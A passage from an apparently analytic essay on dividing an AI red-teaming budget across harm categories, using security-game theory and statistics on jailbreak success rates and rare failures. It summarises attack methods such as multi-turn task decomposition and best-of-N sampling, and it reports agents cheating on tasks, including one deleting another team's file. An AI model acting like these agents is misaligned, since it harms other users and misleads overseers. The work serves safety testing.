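Short preparation times matter too. If each category in the main example needed 10 hours of preparation, C's 13.9 hours would leave fewer than four hours for testing and a 92% chance of a miss. Giving C about 39 hours in 36% of draws and none in the rest uses the same time on average and lowers the chance of a miss to 84%. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* suggests that bug-hunting systems face a similar delay. A model may be able to recognise a bug but still need many failed runs before it assembles the right files and assumptions.

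### Does the exponential law fit AI red-teaming?

An exponential curve fits well when a single harmful request is attacked repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, checked this on data from jailbreak attempts against Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 models. The results followed the exponential curve on each of 159 harmful prompts.

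The average over all the prompts usually followed a power law instead, with the share of prompts still unbroken falling in proportion to k raised to a negative power, which is much slower in the long run. Schaeffer and colleagues show that the difference comes from a small number of very resistant prompts. The easy prompts break early, so after many attempts nearly all those that remain are hard. The power law requires enough prompts with a success rate close to zero. One small Llama model had none, since every prompt broke within the sampling budget, and its average fell faster than any power law.

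A failure category behaves more like an average over prompts than like a single prompt, because the developer doesn't know in advance how hard its failure will be to find. Suppose the rate λ has an exponential distribution with mean 0.02. The average chance of a miss after b hours is then 1/(1 + 0.02b), which is approximately a power law when b is large. The best split of 100 hours is 58.7 for A, 37.0 for B and 4.3 for C, which leaves a largest residual harm of 4.6. Reducing that harm to 1 takes 1,050 hours, compared with 334 under the exponential law. A developer who assumed a constant rate would be moderately wrong about the first 100 hours and would badly underestimate the time needed to make the system safe.

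The case for a fixed plan survives, because an average of convex curves is also convex.

Researchers disagree about the exact shape of the average curve. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1, which produces a power law. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the power law is only approximate. He models prompt difficulty as roughly log-normal, so the exponent itself grows slowly with the number of attempts. He fitted his model to at most 100 variations of each prompt on five open language models with 3 to 9 billion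 parameters, and it predicted the results for up to 10,000 variations. For a developer with a few hundred hours, the difference between these two curves matters less than the difference between either one and a plain exponential.

Feng and colleagues also found that a method that does worse at first can do better later. Against GPT-4.1-mini, making small random changes to a prompt's text had a lower success rate than a rival method on the first attempt but a higher one by the fifteenth. A developer who relies on early results may therefore stop the wrong tests.

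All this work concerns independent attempts. Biroli says his model leaves out attacks that build on earlier responses, which human red-teamers use. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to practice with STING, an automated attacker that breaks a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and adjusts its messages when an AI agent refuses. It had up to ten strategies for each of 176 prompts, with up to ten turns per strategy.

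They analysed the number of strategies tried until the first jailbreak using survival analysis, which statisticians developed for data such as patients' survival times. Prompts that withstand all ten strategies are "censored", meaning they are counted as lasting at least that long but not as safe. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of prompts still unbroken by multiplying together the fractions of remaining prompts that survive each strategy. If 20 of 100 prompts break under the first strategy and 12 of the remaining 80 under the second, the estimated share still unbroken is 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68.

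This gives a direct test of the exponential law, under which the fraction that breaks should be the same at every step. In the made-up numbers it falls from 20% to 15%, which suggests the easy prompts break first. Talokar and colleagues' results also suggest a falling rate. When the attacker's budget doubled from five strategies to ten, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for completing harmful tasks rose from 28.0% to 32.3%. If the score measured the chance of a jailbreak, a constant rate would have raised it to 48%. It actually measures how much of each task the agent carried out, so the comparison is rough, but the gap between 32.3% and 48% is wide.

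Their method can also compare difficulty across conditions. A hazard ratio is the factor by which a condition multiplies the chance that the next strategy succeeds, which corresponds to multiplying λ. For Qwen3-Next, attacks in Telugu had a hazard ratio between 0.44 and 0.74 relative to English, so a tester would need roughly 1.4 to 2.3 times as many strategies for the same chance of a finding. This seems to be because the agent used its tools badly in Telugu and often failed to finish the harmful task. A low λ can therefore come from an incompetent model as well as a safe one, and the next upgrade may remove the incompetence. Reliable values of λ for a whole list of categories are even harder to get.

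### If the developer knew how often each attack would come

The minimax split assumes an adversary who picks the worst gap. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, compare this "strategic" risk with "probabilistic" risk, where chance decides which site is hit. They assume that each unit of resources reduces the damage at a site by a constant amount. The best policy against chance is then to concentrate resources on the sites where they have the most impact, while the best policy against an adversary is to spread them to protect the most vulnerable sites. Neither policy matches the common practice of dividing resources in proportion to risk.

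With diminishing returns, even a developer facing pure chance will usually divide its hours. If p is the known probability that an attack falls in a category, the developer should spend each hour where it removes the most expected loss. This is a version of Koopman's original problem, in which the searcher knows how likely the target is to be in each place, and the solution has the same logarithmic form:

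b = ln(pφλ/μ)/λ,

where μ is a constant that makes the hours add up to the budget. If all five categories are equally likely and equally hard to test, this gives exactly the minimax split. Once C is four times harder to test, the two plans move in opposite directions.

| Plan, with C harder to test | Hours for A, B, C | Largest residual harm | Average loss if attacks are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
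| Minimax | 41.6, 30.5, 27.9 | 4.35 | 3.21 |
| Lowest average loss | 55.6, 44.4, 0 | 5 | 2.92 |

The minimax plan doubles C's hours because an adversary would otherwise target C. The other plan spends no time on C, since an hour there now achieves so little. The plans would be the same only if the frequencies of attacks on A, B and C were proportional to 1/λ. Those are the adversary's frequencies at the saddle point, where it exploits C two thirds of the time.

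Real logs are more likely to contain many small abuses and few serious ones. Suppose 5% of attacks fall in A, 5% in B, 10% in C, 30% in D and 50% in E, and all five categories are equally difficult. The plan with the lowest average loss spends 20.4 hours each on A, C and E, 9.3 on B and 29.5 on D. As long as attackers keep to this mix, its average loss is 1.66 per attack, compared with 1.86 for the minimax split. If they move to A or B, its loss is 6.65 per attack, while the minimax split's is 3.78.

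## Estimating harm weights and failure rates

All the formulas so far start from a list of harm weights, which the developer has to write down before the testing that would show how bad each category is. A harm weight combines two quantities:

φ = severity × P(an attempt succeeds if nobody has tested the category).

A failure's weight is its severity multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a severity of 1,000 with a 1% chance gives the same weight, 10, as a severity of 20 with a 50% chance. Testers can measure how often attempts succeed, but estimating severity requires evidence about what happens in the world afterwards.

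### What a wrong weight costs

Suppose category D's true harm weight is 6, but the basic game used 2. The mix from that game leaves D uncovered, so the adversary exploits it and the developer loses 6. With the right weight, D would have joined A, B and C in the active set. The sum of 1/φ would have been 0.592, and the expected loss would have been 2/0.592 = 3.38.

The opposite mistake, overestimating D's weight, increases the loss less. If the developer believes D's weight is 6 when it is really 2, it wastes 0.44 of coverage on D, and the loss is 3.38 instead of 2.35.

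In a category with some coverage, residual harm grows in proportion to the error. If C's true weight is 10 instead of 5, its residual harm doubles to 4.71, while the correct mix would have limited the loss to 3.08.

Only the ratios between weights affect the mix, so a developer whose weights are all ten times too high still divides its budget correctly. If the errors are uneven but every estimate is within a factor of two of the truth, the loss is at most four times the minimum. This is because overestimates can at most double the minimum loss the developer computes, and underestimates can at most make the actual loss twice that computed value.

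### When the developer knows only a range

For any mix, the residual harm φ(1 − c) is largest when φ is at the top of its range. The safest plan is therefore the ordinary minimax allocation, computed using only the upper end of each range.

In the next table, the developer knows A, B and C exactly, is unsure about D, and has hardly studied E.

| Category | Best guess | Range | Coverage using best guesses | Coverage using upper ends |
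|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.765 | 0.532 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 0.706 | 0.416 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 0.529 | 0.065 |
| D | 2 | 1 to 6 | 0 | 0.221 |
| E | 1 | 0.1 to 20 | 0 | 0.766 |

E now gets the most coverage, although its best guess is the lowest on the list. The plan guarantees a loss of at most 4.68, but if the best guesses are right, the developer still loses 4.68 instead of 2.35. The rule shifts effort towards the categories the developer understands least. It also rewards teams for exaggerating how bad their categories might be.

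Studying E may be a better use of money than testing it. If research showed that E's weight couldn't exceed 3, the guaranteed loss would fall to 3.38. The developer would have to buy 0.83 more units of coverage to get the same improvement.

A less cautious rule is to minimise the largest regret, which is the gap between the actual loss and the lowest loss possible with the true weights. Suppose only D's weight is uncertain and lies between 2 and 6.

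| Mix | Coverage of D | Loss if D's weight is 2 | Loss if D's weight is 6 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes 2 | 0 | 2.35 | 6 | 2.62 |
| Assumes 6 | 0.437 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 1.03 |
| Smallest regret | 0.314 | 3.09 | 4.12 | 0.74 |

The last mix is a reasonable choice for a developer who could survive a loss of 4.12. It gives up the guarantee of 3.38.

### Evidence on severity

For common failures, developers can look at past incidents. One source is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a collection of 3,607 unverified public user reports of AI agents misbehaving. It rates 40.7% of the reports as negligible, 38.1% as minor, 17.1% as significant and 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

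Turning such ratings into harm weights requires a scale, and the choice of scale strongly affects the result. If a minor incident counts as 1, a significant one as 10 and a severe one as 100, the 121 severe incidents make up 62% of the total harm. If a severe incident counts as 1,000 instead, they make up 94%. A red team that scores severity from 1 to 5 and uses those scores as weights implicitly assumes that its worst category does only five times as much harm as its mildest.

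For the most serious categories, such as help with biological weapons, there are hardly any incidents to count, so the developer has to rely on expert judgment, and the ranges will be wide.

### Evidence on how often attempts succeed

Success rates are easier to measure, but they vary widely between models. Gray Swan gives these results for three models released in November 2026:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse | Cheating on ordinary tasks |
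|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% |

The first two columns give the chance that a jailbreak works in one attempt, and the last gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated. Cheating has the lowest of the three rates for both OpenAI models and the highest for Gemini. If the three failures were equally severe, the order of the harm weights would depend on the model, so a developer can't copy the weights from another company's model.

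*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8% across models, using 25 scenarios in 11 environments with five repeats of each variant. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. An average over scenarios can hide a high failure rate in one scenario, which an adversary would look for. A rate of 0.8% could mean 0.8% in every scenario, or 20% in one and zero in the other 24.

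The failure rate also depends on who is attacking and for how long. In Gray Swan's newest public red-teaming competition, held in November 2026, 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts on 26 models. Only 2.8% of the attempts worked, and about three quarters of the participants never succeeded. But even at half that rate, 1.4% per attempt, an adversary who made 50 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The harm weight should therefore reflect the whole campaign that a likely adversary would run.

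Measured rates depend on the method too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of AI agents cheating on cybersecurity tasks. A US government audit found cheating in 0.3% of logs, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited 1,518 runs by 22 models and found cheating in 37.1% of successful runs when nobody had told the models not to cheat. Part of the gap comes from the different denominators, since 37.1% of successful runs is about 15% of all runs.

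Automated judges can overstate or understate failure rates. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested attacks that try to make an agent send data out of a secure environment. In one family of attacks, a language model judge reported success in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the model under attack, but the agents had only described the malicious commands and had sent nothing. In another family, the judge reported no successes against Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the agent had run network commands in 30% of cases.

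### How much a clean result proves

In many categories, the testers will find no failures. If a model fails 1% of the time, it passes n independent tests with probability 0.99ⁿ, which drops below 5% at n = 299. So 299 tests without a failure rule out a failure rate of 1% or more at the 5% level. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 tests. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n tests without a failure is about 3/n.

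A developer with 12 categories needs 3,588 tests for the 1% standard and 35,940 for the 0.1% standard. The 5% risk of a false pass applies to each category separately. If all 12 had a failure rate of 1%, there would be a 46% chance that at least one would pass. Keeping that chance below 5% takes 546 tests per category, or 6,552 in total. For the 0.1% standard, the total is 65,736.

These figures assume independent tests, but benchmark prompts often come from a few templates. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so about 570 prompts are equivalent to 299 independent ones.

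Tests that find no failures also provide the upper limits needed for the minimax allocation. After n such tests, a category's harm weight is at most about 3/n times its severity. The developer can minimize the largest of these limits by dividing the tests in proportion to severity. For example, with severities of 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1, 2,600 tests would split into 1,000, 800, 500, 200 and 100, and every limit would be 0.03. An even split would leave a limit of 0.058 in the worst category. Proportional division did poorly in the basic game, but it works best here because doubling a category's tests halves its limit.

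### When no feasible benchmark is large enough

Kaur argues that below some failure rate, no benchmark of feasible size can certify a model as safe. Kaur works for the research arm of APIsec, a security company, which is some reason to check the derivation by hand.

Suppose the failure rate is either p or p/2. For small p, the chance of n clean results is about exp(−pn) at the higher rate and exp(−pn/2) at the lower rate, so a clean run multiplies the odds of the higher rate by exp(−pn/2). To halve the odds, pn/2 must be at least 0.693, so n must be at least 1.386/p. If 100,000 prompts is the most anyone can run, the lowest p for which a clean run can halve the odds is about 1.4 in 100,000, the rate cited in the first section. For that p, the chance of 100,000 clean results is about 25% if the failure rate is p and 50% if it is p/2, which confirms that the odds halve.

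The boundary depends on how far the evaluator requires the odds to fall, and halving them is a weak standard. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the two hypotheses are equally likely at the start. Kaur's decision rule then requires the odds to fall a hundredfold, which raises the boundary to 9.2 in 100,000.

The limit of 100,000 prompts is also a choice. Gray Swan's November competition averaged about 219,000 attempts per model. That would lower the original boundary to 0.6 in 100,000 if the attempts were independent, but they aren't, because red-teamers build on what has already worked. Whatever the limit, a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests.

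Skilled attacks can provide more evidence per trial. In Kaur's illustration, a red-team campaign breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. One campaign that fails to break the model then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts in a category with a feared failure rate of 0.1%. The developer has to know both percentages to use this result, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports even the first. The whole campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts it contains. The share of prompts that succeed in an adaptive search is not a failure rate, because the search steers towards failures.

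### Estimating failures too rare to see

Two methods get more information from each prompt by estimating the probability that it will produce a harmful answer, even if none has appeared yet.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how likely the worst prompt is to produce a harmful output among many more prompts than anyone has tested. They measure this probability for every prompt in a small test set and take the ten largest values. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that in the tail of the distribution, the negative logarithm of the worst probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. They fit this power law to the ten values and extrapolate to the larger number of prompts.

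For example, suppose the pattern gives a worst probability of 0.0001 for 100 prompts and 0.01 for 1,000. The tenfold increase in prompts halves the logarithm, which is the same as taking the square root of the probability. Repeating this step gives forecasts of 0.1 for 10,000 prompts and about 0.32 for 100,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the data. Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easy to compute but misses other wordings.

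They also used the forecasts to divide a red-teaming budget between two models that write attack prompts, one cheap and one expensive. The forecasts picked the better model in 63% of 223 settings, a modest gain over the 54% from always making the more common choice. The gain was largest where a wrong choice would matter most, with the forecasts right 79% of the time when the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100.

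Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the change, a technique called importance sampling. If the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version does so 20% of the time, each harmful answer from the unsafe version counts as 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005 of an answer. In 500 samples from the unsafe version, about 100 will be harmful. Together they count as 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original rate of 0.0001. Sampling the original model 500 times would probably produce no harmful answers.

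On standard tests, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also show that sampling one answer per prompt can miss much harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but when asked 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Rewording a request can change its probability of success by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, one question about spreading xenophobia had a success probability of about one in a million, and the most effective of 25 ordinary paraphrases raised it to 19%. A developer can therefore learn little about a category from one wording, and needs to measure many wordings before it can forecast the worst one.

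Importance sampling requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering. Jones and colleagues assume in their forecasts that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, which won't be true if an adversary adapts to the model.

### Dividing a small scouting budget

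A developer with no data might spend a small part of its budget on a first look at every category. Saban compares two ways of dividing this first-look budget, using tests of ability in areas such as mathematics and coding. Grouping the tasks by which models failed them gave 25 groups, and he checked how well a small sample could rank a model's weaknesses across them. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

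| Tasks sampled | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to group size | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Even split | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The even split fails at 25 tasks because it gives each group one task, and Saban requires at least three to estimate a group's failure rate. The proportional method first gives each group three tasks, then divides the rest by group size. Ten tasks are enough for only three groups, so the high scores on the left probably describe only a few of the 25 groups. The groupings also used data from the models under test. When Saban left each model out of the grouping, the proportional method scored 0.33 at 10 and 25 tasks and 0.81 at 50.

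With a very small budget, it seems better to test a few categories properly than to test all of them once. Above about 100 tasks, the even split does slightly better because it doesn't neglect small groups. Neither method would help much with rare harms, since three tests without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%.

### Failures on nobody's list

All of these methods estimate weights only for categories that someone has already named. Suppose the developer hasn't thought of a sixth category, with a harm weight of 9. The developer computes a value of 2.35, but an adversary who finds the missing category can cause a loss of 9. If the category had been on the list, the same budget would have held the loss to 3.73.

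Using the upper ends of the ranges doesn't help with a missing category, because it has no range. Clean results don't help either. Kaur points out that a benchmark can give clean results even when failures are common in use, if those failures occur on inputs the benchmark almost never includes.

Existing lists seem to leave a lot out. In the collection of user reports, 43.1% are labeled "other misalignment", the second most common label, though some of these also have a more specific label. Saban's results suggest that headings chosen in advance may also group failures wrongly. About 87% of his groups contained tasks from more than one benchmark, because the same models failed on tasks with quite different subjects.

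A developer can set aside part of its budget for open-ended testing, in which red-teamers look for failures that fit none of the listed categories. In the five-category example, setting aside 0.1 units of coverage raises the worst expected loss on the listed categories from 2.35 to 2.59. The developer can't calculate the benefit in the same way, because it depends on the harm weight of a failure that nobody has thought of.

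## When tests overlap or failures combine

Testing a chatbot in a new language can turn up failures in several harm categories at once. An adversary can also combine two minor failures into a serious one. The basic game excludes both cases because it assumes that each unit of testing serves one category and that the total loss is the sum of the individual losses. The two problems are separate, but they can make the optimal mix hard to compute for the same reason.

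### Test suites that cover several categories

The earlier example had five categories, A to E, with harm weights of 10, 8, 5, 2 and 1. Suppose the developer's tests now come in four suites, which cover A and B, A and C, B and C, and D and E, and the developer can run two of them. Any two of the first three suites cover A, B and C but leave D and E uncovered. Running the D–E suite with one of the others leaves one of A, B and C uncovered.

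| Suites the developer runs | Categories left open | Probability in the best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Any two of A–B, A–C and B–C | D and E | 0.541 |
| A–B and D–E | C | 0.216 |
| A–C and D–E | B | 0.135 |
| B–C and D–E | A | 0.108 |

This lottery gives A, B, C and D the same residual harm of 1.08, down from 2.35 under the best mix when each test covered only one category. No other lottery does better, because every plan leaves at least one of these four categories open, and each open category adds 1.08 to the expected harm when an adversary chooses among the four with probabilities proportional to 1/φ.

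Adding the probabilities of running A–B and A–C overstates A's coverage if both suites can run in the same draw. A linear program that calculates coverage this way gives a loss of 0.70, lower than any lottery can achieve. Its solution runs an average of 1.35 of the first three suites per draw, so it must sometimes run two of them together. Any two of these suites share a category, and the program counts both tests of that category even though the second adds nothing in the basic game.

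### The optimal mix is as hard to find as the best single plan

Finding the optimal mix of plans is closely tied to a simpler problem, in which the developer knows the probability that the adversary will exploit each category and looks for the single plan that prevents the most expected harm. Covering a category prevents expected harm equal to this probability times the category's harm weight. Xu proves that, for any fixed set of possible plans, a polynomial-time algorithm exists for the simpler problem if and only if one exists for finding the optimal mix.

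One direction works by building up the mix from single plans. In the original game, where the developer can cover any two categories, it takes three rounds:

| Plans considered so far | Adversary's best attack probabilities | Expected loss | Best single plan against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | C always | 5 | A and C |
| The above, plus A and C | B 0.385, C 0.615 | 3.08 | B and C |
| The above, plus B and C | A 0.235, B 0.294, C 0.471 | 2.35 | No improvement |

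When no single plan improves on the current mix, that mix is optimal. The developer never has to list all ten plans, or the trillions in a larger game. Engineers call this column generation, and Xu recommends it in practice. The proof uses the ellipsoid method, which is slower but guaranteed to run in polynomial time. The resulting lottery needs at most one more plan than there are categories.

Conversely, and less obviously, anyone who can compute the optimal mix for every list of payoffs can also find the best single plan. Xu's argument uses games to test whether a list of coverages is achievable, and it carries over to harm weights. If the list requires coverage c in some category, that category gets a harm weight of 1/(1 − c). Its residual harm is then at most 1 exactly when its actual coverage is at least c. The value of the game is therefore at most 1 exactly when some lottery achieves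 the whole list.

For example, a developer who covers two of three categories can achieve coverages of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, because the harm weights are 5, 3.33 and 2 and the value is exactly 1. Raising the first coverage to 0.9 increases the first weight to 10 and the value to 1.11, so that list is not achievable. By a classical result in optimisation, an algorithm that can test any list in this way can also find an achievable list that prevents the most harm. At least one such list always corresponds to a single plan.

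The theorem covers every possible list of payoffs for a fixed set of plans, so a game with particular payoffs can be easier to solve than its set of plans suggests. Suppose an AI agent has six tools, each pair of tools is a failure category, and the suite for a tool covers all five pairs that include it. If all 15 pairs are equally harmful, the developer can pick two tools at random and run their suites, which covers each pair 60% of the time. By symmetry, no other mix does better. But with unequal weights and a long list of tools, finding the best set of tools is NP-hard.

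Xu proves the same equivalence for games that are not zero-sum, provided the adversary exploits only one category. The proof covers a developer who commits first and one who wants the best or worst Nash equilibrium. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* extends the result for Nash equilibria to adversaries who exploit several categories, as long as harms are additive. The linear-time algorithm for additive games is fast partly because the best single plan is easy to find.

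### Easy and hard sets of plans

With Xu's theorem, a developer can judge how hard its allocation problem is by asking what a single plan looks like.

| What the developer can choose | How to find the best single plan | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Any B categories | Sort them by preventable harm and take the top B | Easy |
| One category for each specialised tester | Match testers to categories | Easy |
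| A schedule for each tester, where one task limits the next | Find the best routes through a network of times and tasks | Easy |
| Any B suites, which may overlap | Solve a maximum-coverage problem | NP-hard |
| Categories that each have their own fixed cost | Solve a knapsack problem | NP-hard |
| Tests that each need several scarce tools | Solve a packing problem | NP-hard |

The knapsack problem is the easiest of the hard cases. Dynamic programming, which builds the answer from solutions for smaller budgets, solves it quickly when each test uses a modest whole number of budget units, such as hours.

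For overlapping suites, a greedy method gives a reasonable plan. It starts with the suite that prevents the most harm, then repeatedly adds the suite that prevents the most additional harm. Suppose covering four categories would prevent harms of 3, 3, 2 and 2, and three suites cover the first and second categories, the first and third, and the second and fourth. If the budget allows two suites, the greedy method picks the first suite, which prevents 6, and then one of the others, which adds 2, for a total of 8. The second and third suites together would prevent all 10.

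A standard result guarantees that the greedy plan prevents at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the harm that the best plan prevents. For two suites, the guarantee is 75%. Even so, the greedy plan can leave several times as much harm as the best plan. If the best plan prevents 90% of the harm, a greedy plan that prevents only 57% would still meet the 63% guarantee, but it would leave 43% of the harm instead of 10%, more than four times as much.

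A greedy plan also can't fully replace the best single plan when a developer builds a mix. If an algorithm can get as close as desired to the best plan, the developer can get as close as desired to the optimal mix. Xu leaves open how weaker approximations affect the result.

### The boundary between pairs and triples

In 2010, Korzhyk and colleagues showed how much overlap it takes to make the problem hard when a defender commits first against a single attack. In the table, testers are interchangeable if any of them can run any suite.

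| Testers | One category per suite | Pairs that link two separate groups | Any pairs | Three or more categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable | Easy | Easy | Easy | NP-hard |
| Specialised | Easy | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

All the hardness results hold even in zero-sum games. The second kind of suite comes from scheduling air marshals, whose tours each pair an outbound flight with a return flight. A red team's suites would have this structure if each tested one kind of misuse by people and one kind of error by agents.

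When testers are interchangeable and each suite covers two categories, finding the best single plan is a version of the matching problem, which has a fast algorithm. The four-suite example above belongs to this class. When each suite covers three categories, the problem includes a well-known hard problem. Suppose 300 categories are equally harmful and the developer can run 100 suites of three. The value of the game is zero only if there is a set of 100 suites that covers every category without overlap, and deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard.

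When testers specialise, adding their coverage probabilities can overstate coverage even if each suite covers only two categories. Suppose there are four categories, each with a harm weight of 4. One tester can cover the first and second or the third and fourth, and another can cover the second and third or the first and fourth. If each tester chooses between their two suites with equal probability, adding the probabilities would give complete coverage and no loss. But whichever suites they choose, they cover one category twice and leave one open, so the minimax expected loss is actually 1.

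Most test suites probably cover more than two categories, so most red teams face the hard case. This matters less for a small team, because choosing 4 of 12 suites gives only 495 plans, and a computer can list them all. Choosing 20 of 60 gives about 4 × 10¹⁵. For cases between these extremes, Clanin and Bhattacharya point to ASPEN, a 2010 algorithm for scheduling air marshals that uses ORIGAMI to rule out groups of plans. They also cite a 2013 result by Letchford and Conitzer showing that some large suites remain manageable, such as those that each cover consecutive categories along a line, like levels of attack difficulty.

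### When contributions add, a linear program is enough

The shortcut of adding probabilities is correct whenever no plan counts the same coverage twice. It works for specialised testers who each cover one category, a case Korzhyk and colleagues solve with linear programs (see the section on single attacks).

Dividing testing by the hour gives another exception, because a second hour on a category is no longer wasted. Under the exponential law, what matters is the total effort in each category, and effort adds up across suites. If suite s finds failures in category i at a rate of λᵢₛ per hour and runs for hₛ hours, the residual harm is φᵢ exp(−Σλᵢₛhₛ). Taking logarithms gives one linear condition for each category:

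Σ λᵢₛhₛ ≥ ln φᵢ − ln v.

The developer therefore minimises ln v subject to these conditions and the limit on total hours. This is a linear program no matter how many categories each suite covers.

Suppose each hour spent on any of the four suites above finds failures at a rate of 0.02 in both of the suite's categories. The best split of 100 hours is then 52.4 for A–B, 28.9 for A–C, 17.8 for B–C and 0.9 for D–E. The largest residual harm is 1.97, compared with 3.78 when each hour tested only one category. The combinatorial difficulty comes from having to run a suite completely or not at all, so a team that can stop a suite partway largely avoids it, unless the suites need long preparation.

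### Harms that do more together than apart

Suppose each test covers one category again, but the adversary exploits two categories and their harms interact. For example, an agent that only reads files it shouldn't, or only sends messages without permission, may do limited damage, but an agent that does both can leak the files.

A new game has three categories, A, B and C, with harm weights of 3, 3 and 4. Exploiting A and B together causes a loss of 10 instead of 6. Exploiting either of the other pairs causes a loss of 7, the sum of its weights. The developer can cover one category.

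A developer who ignores the interaction covers A, B and C with probabilities 0.273, 0.273 and 0.455, and expects to lose 4.36. But the adversary will exploit both A and B, so the developer loses 10 when it has covered C and 3 otherwise, an average of 6.18.

The optimal mix is 0.368 for A, 0.368 for B and 0.263 for C. C gets the least coverage, although it is the most harmful category on its own, because covering either A or B prevents the dangerous combination of the two. Every pair causes an expected loss of 4.84. The adversary can force the same loss by choosing the pair A and B 26% of the time and each of the other pairs 37% of the time. Ignoring the interaction raises the loss by 28%.

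The effect can be larger. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* gives an example with a network of 20 nodes, whose value is the sum of the squares of the sizes of its connected parts. Removing node 1 or node 2 alone reduces the value by 39, but removing both splits the network and reduces it by 238. For nodes 3 and 4, the reductions are 75 each and 142 together. The defender protects one of these two pairs. If it adds up the separate harms, it protects nodes 1 and 2 only 34% of the time, while the optimal probability is 63%. The paper doesn't calculate the resulting losses, but its figures imply that an attacker who removes nodes 1 and 2 causes an average loss of about 157 under the additive strategy and 89 under the optimal one.

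### Treating a combination as an extra category

Wang, Liu and Shroff (2016), in *Non-additive Security Games*, handle interactions by adding a "virtual target" for each combination whose harm differs from the sum of its parts' harms. In the three-category game, the virtual target A–B has a harm weight of 10 − 3 − 3 = 4. It counts only when the adversary exploits both categories and the developer has covered neither.

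If f(V) is the harm from exploiting the set V, the weight of a combination U is

m(U) = Σ (−1)^(|U| − |V|) f(V),

where the sum runs over all subsets V of U. For a pair, this is the joint harm minus the two separate harms. For three categories, it is the joint harm minus the harms of the three pairs plus the three separate harms. The weight is negative when harms overlap. If two failures expose the same customer records, each with a harm of 5, the joint harm is still 5 and the pair has a weight of −5.

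The expected loss is then a sum over categories and combinations U. Each term is the weight m(U), times the probability that the adversary exploits everything in U, times the probability that the developer covers nothing in U. Against an adversary who always exploits A and B, the optimal mix above gives 3 × 0.632 for each of the two categories and 4 × 0.263 for the pair, again totaling 4.84.

The size of the problem depends on how many combinations interact. A list of 40 categories has about a trillion subsets, but if only 30 pairs interact, each side needs 70 numbers. If harms are additive, all the combination weights are zero and the model reduces to the earlier one.

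### Why a short description can still be hard to solve

Having few numbers doesn't guarantee a fast algorithm. Wang and colleagues prove an equivalence like Xu's: solving the game is as hard as finding the developer's best single plan. That plan must now account for the virtual targets, which makes it hard to find even when the developer can choose any B categories.

This is because covering either A or B protects the pair A–B. Each category therefore acts like a test suite that covers itself and every dangerous combination it belongs to, and these suites overlap. The six-tool example has the same structure. With many interacting pairs, the developer again faces a coverage problem.

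Interactions stay manageable in some cases:

| How harms interact | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| They add up | Easy |
| They interact only within small, separate groups | Easy |
| Every combination has a negative weight or none, and the number of exploited categories is fixed | Easy if the developer pays a price per category |
| They interact in any way, with two or more categories exploited | NP-hard in general |

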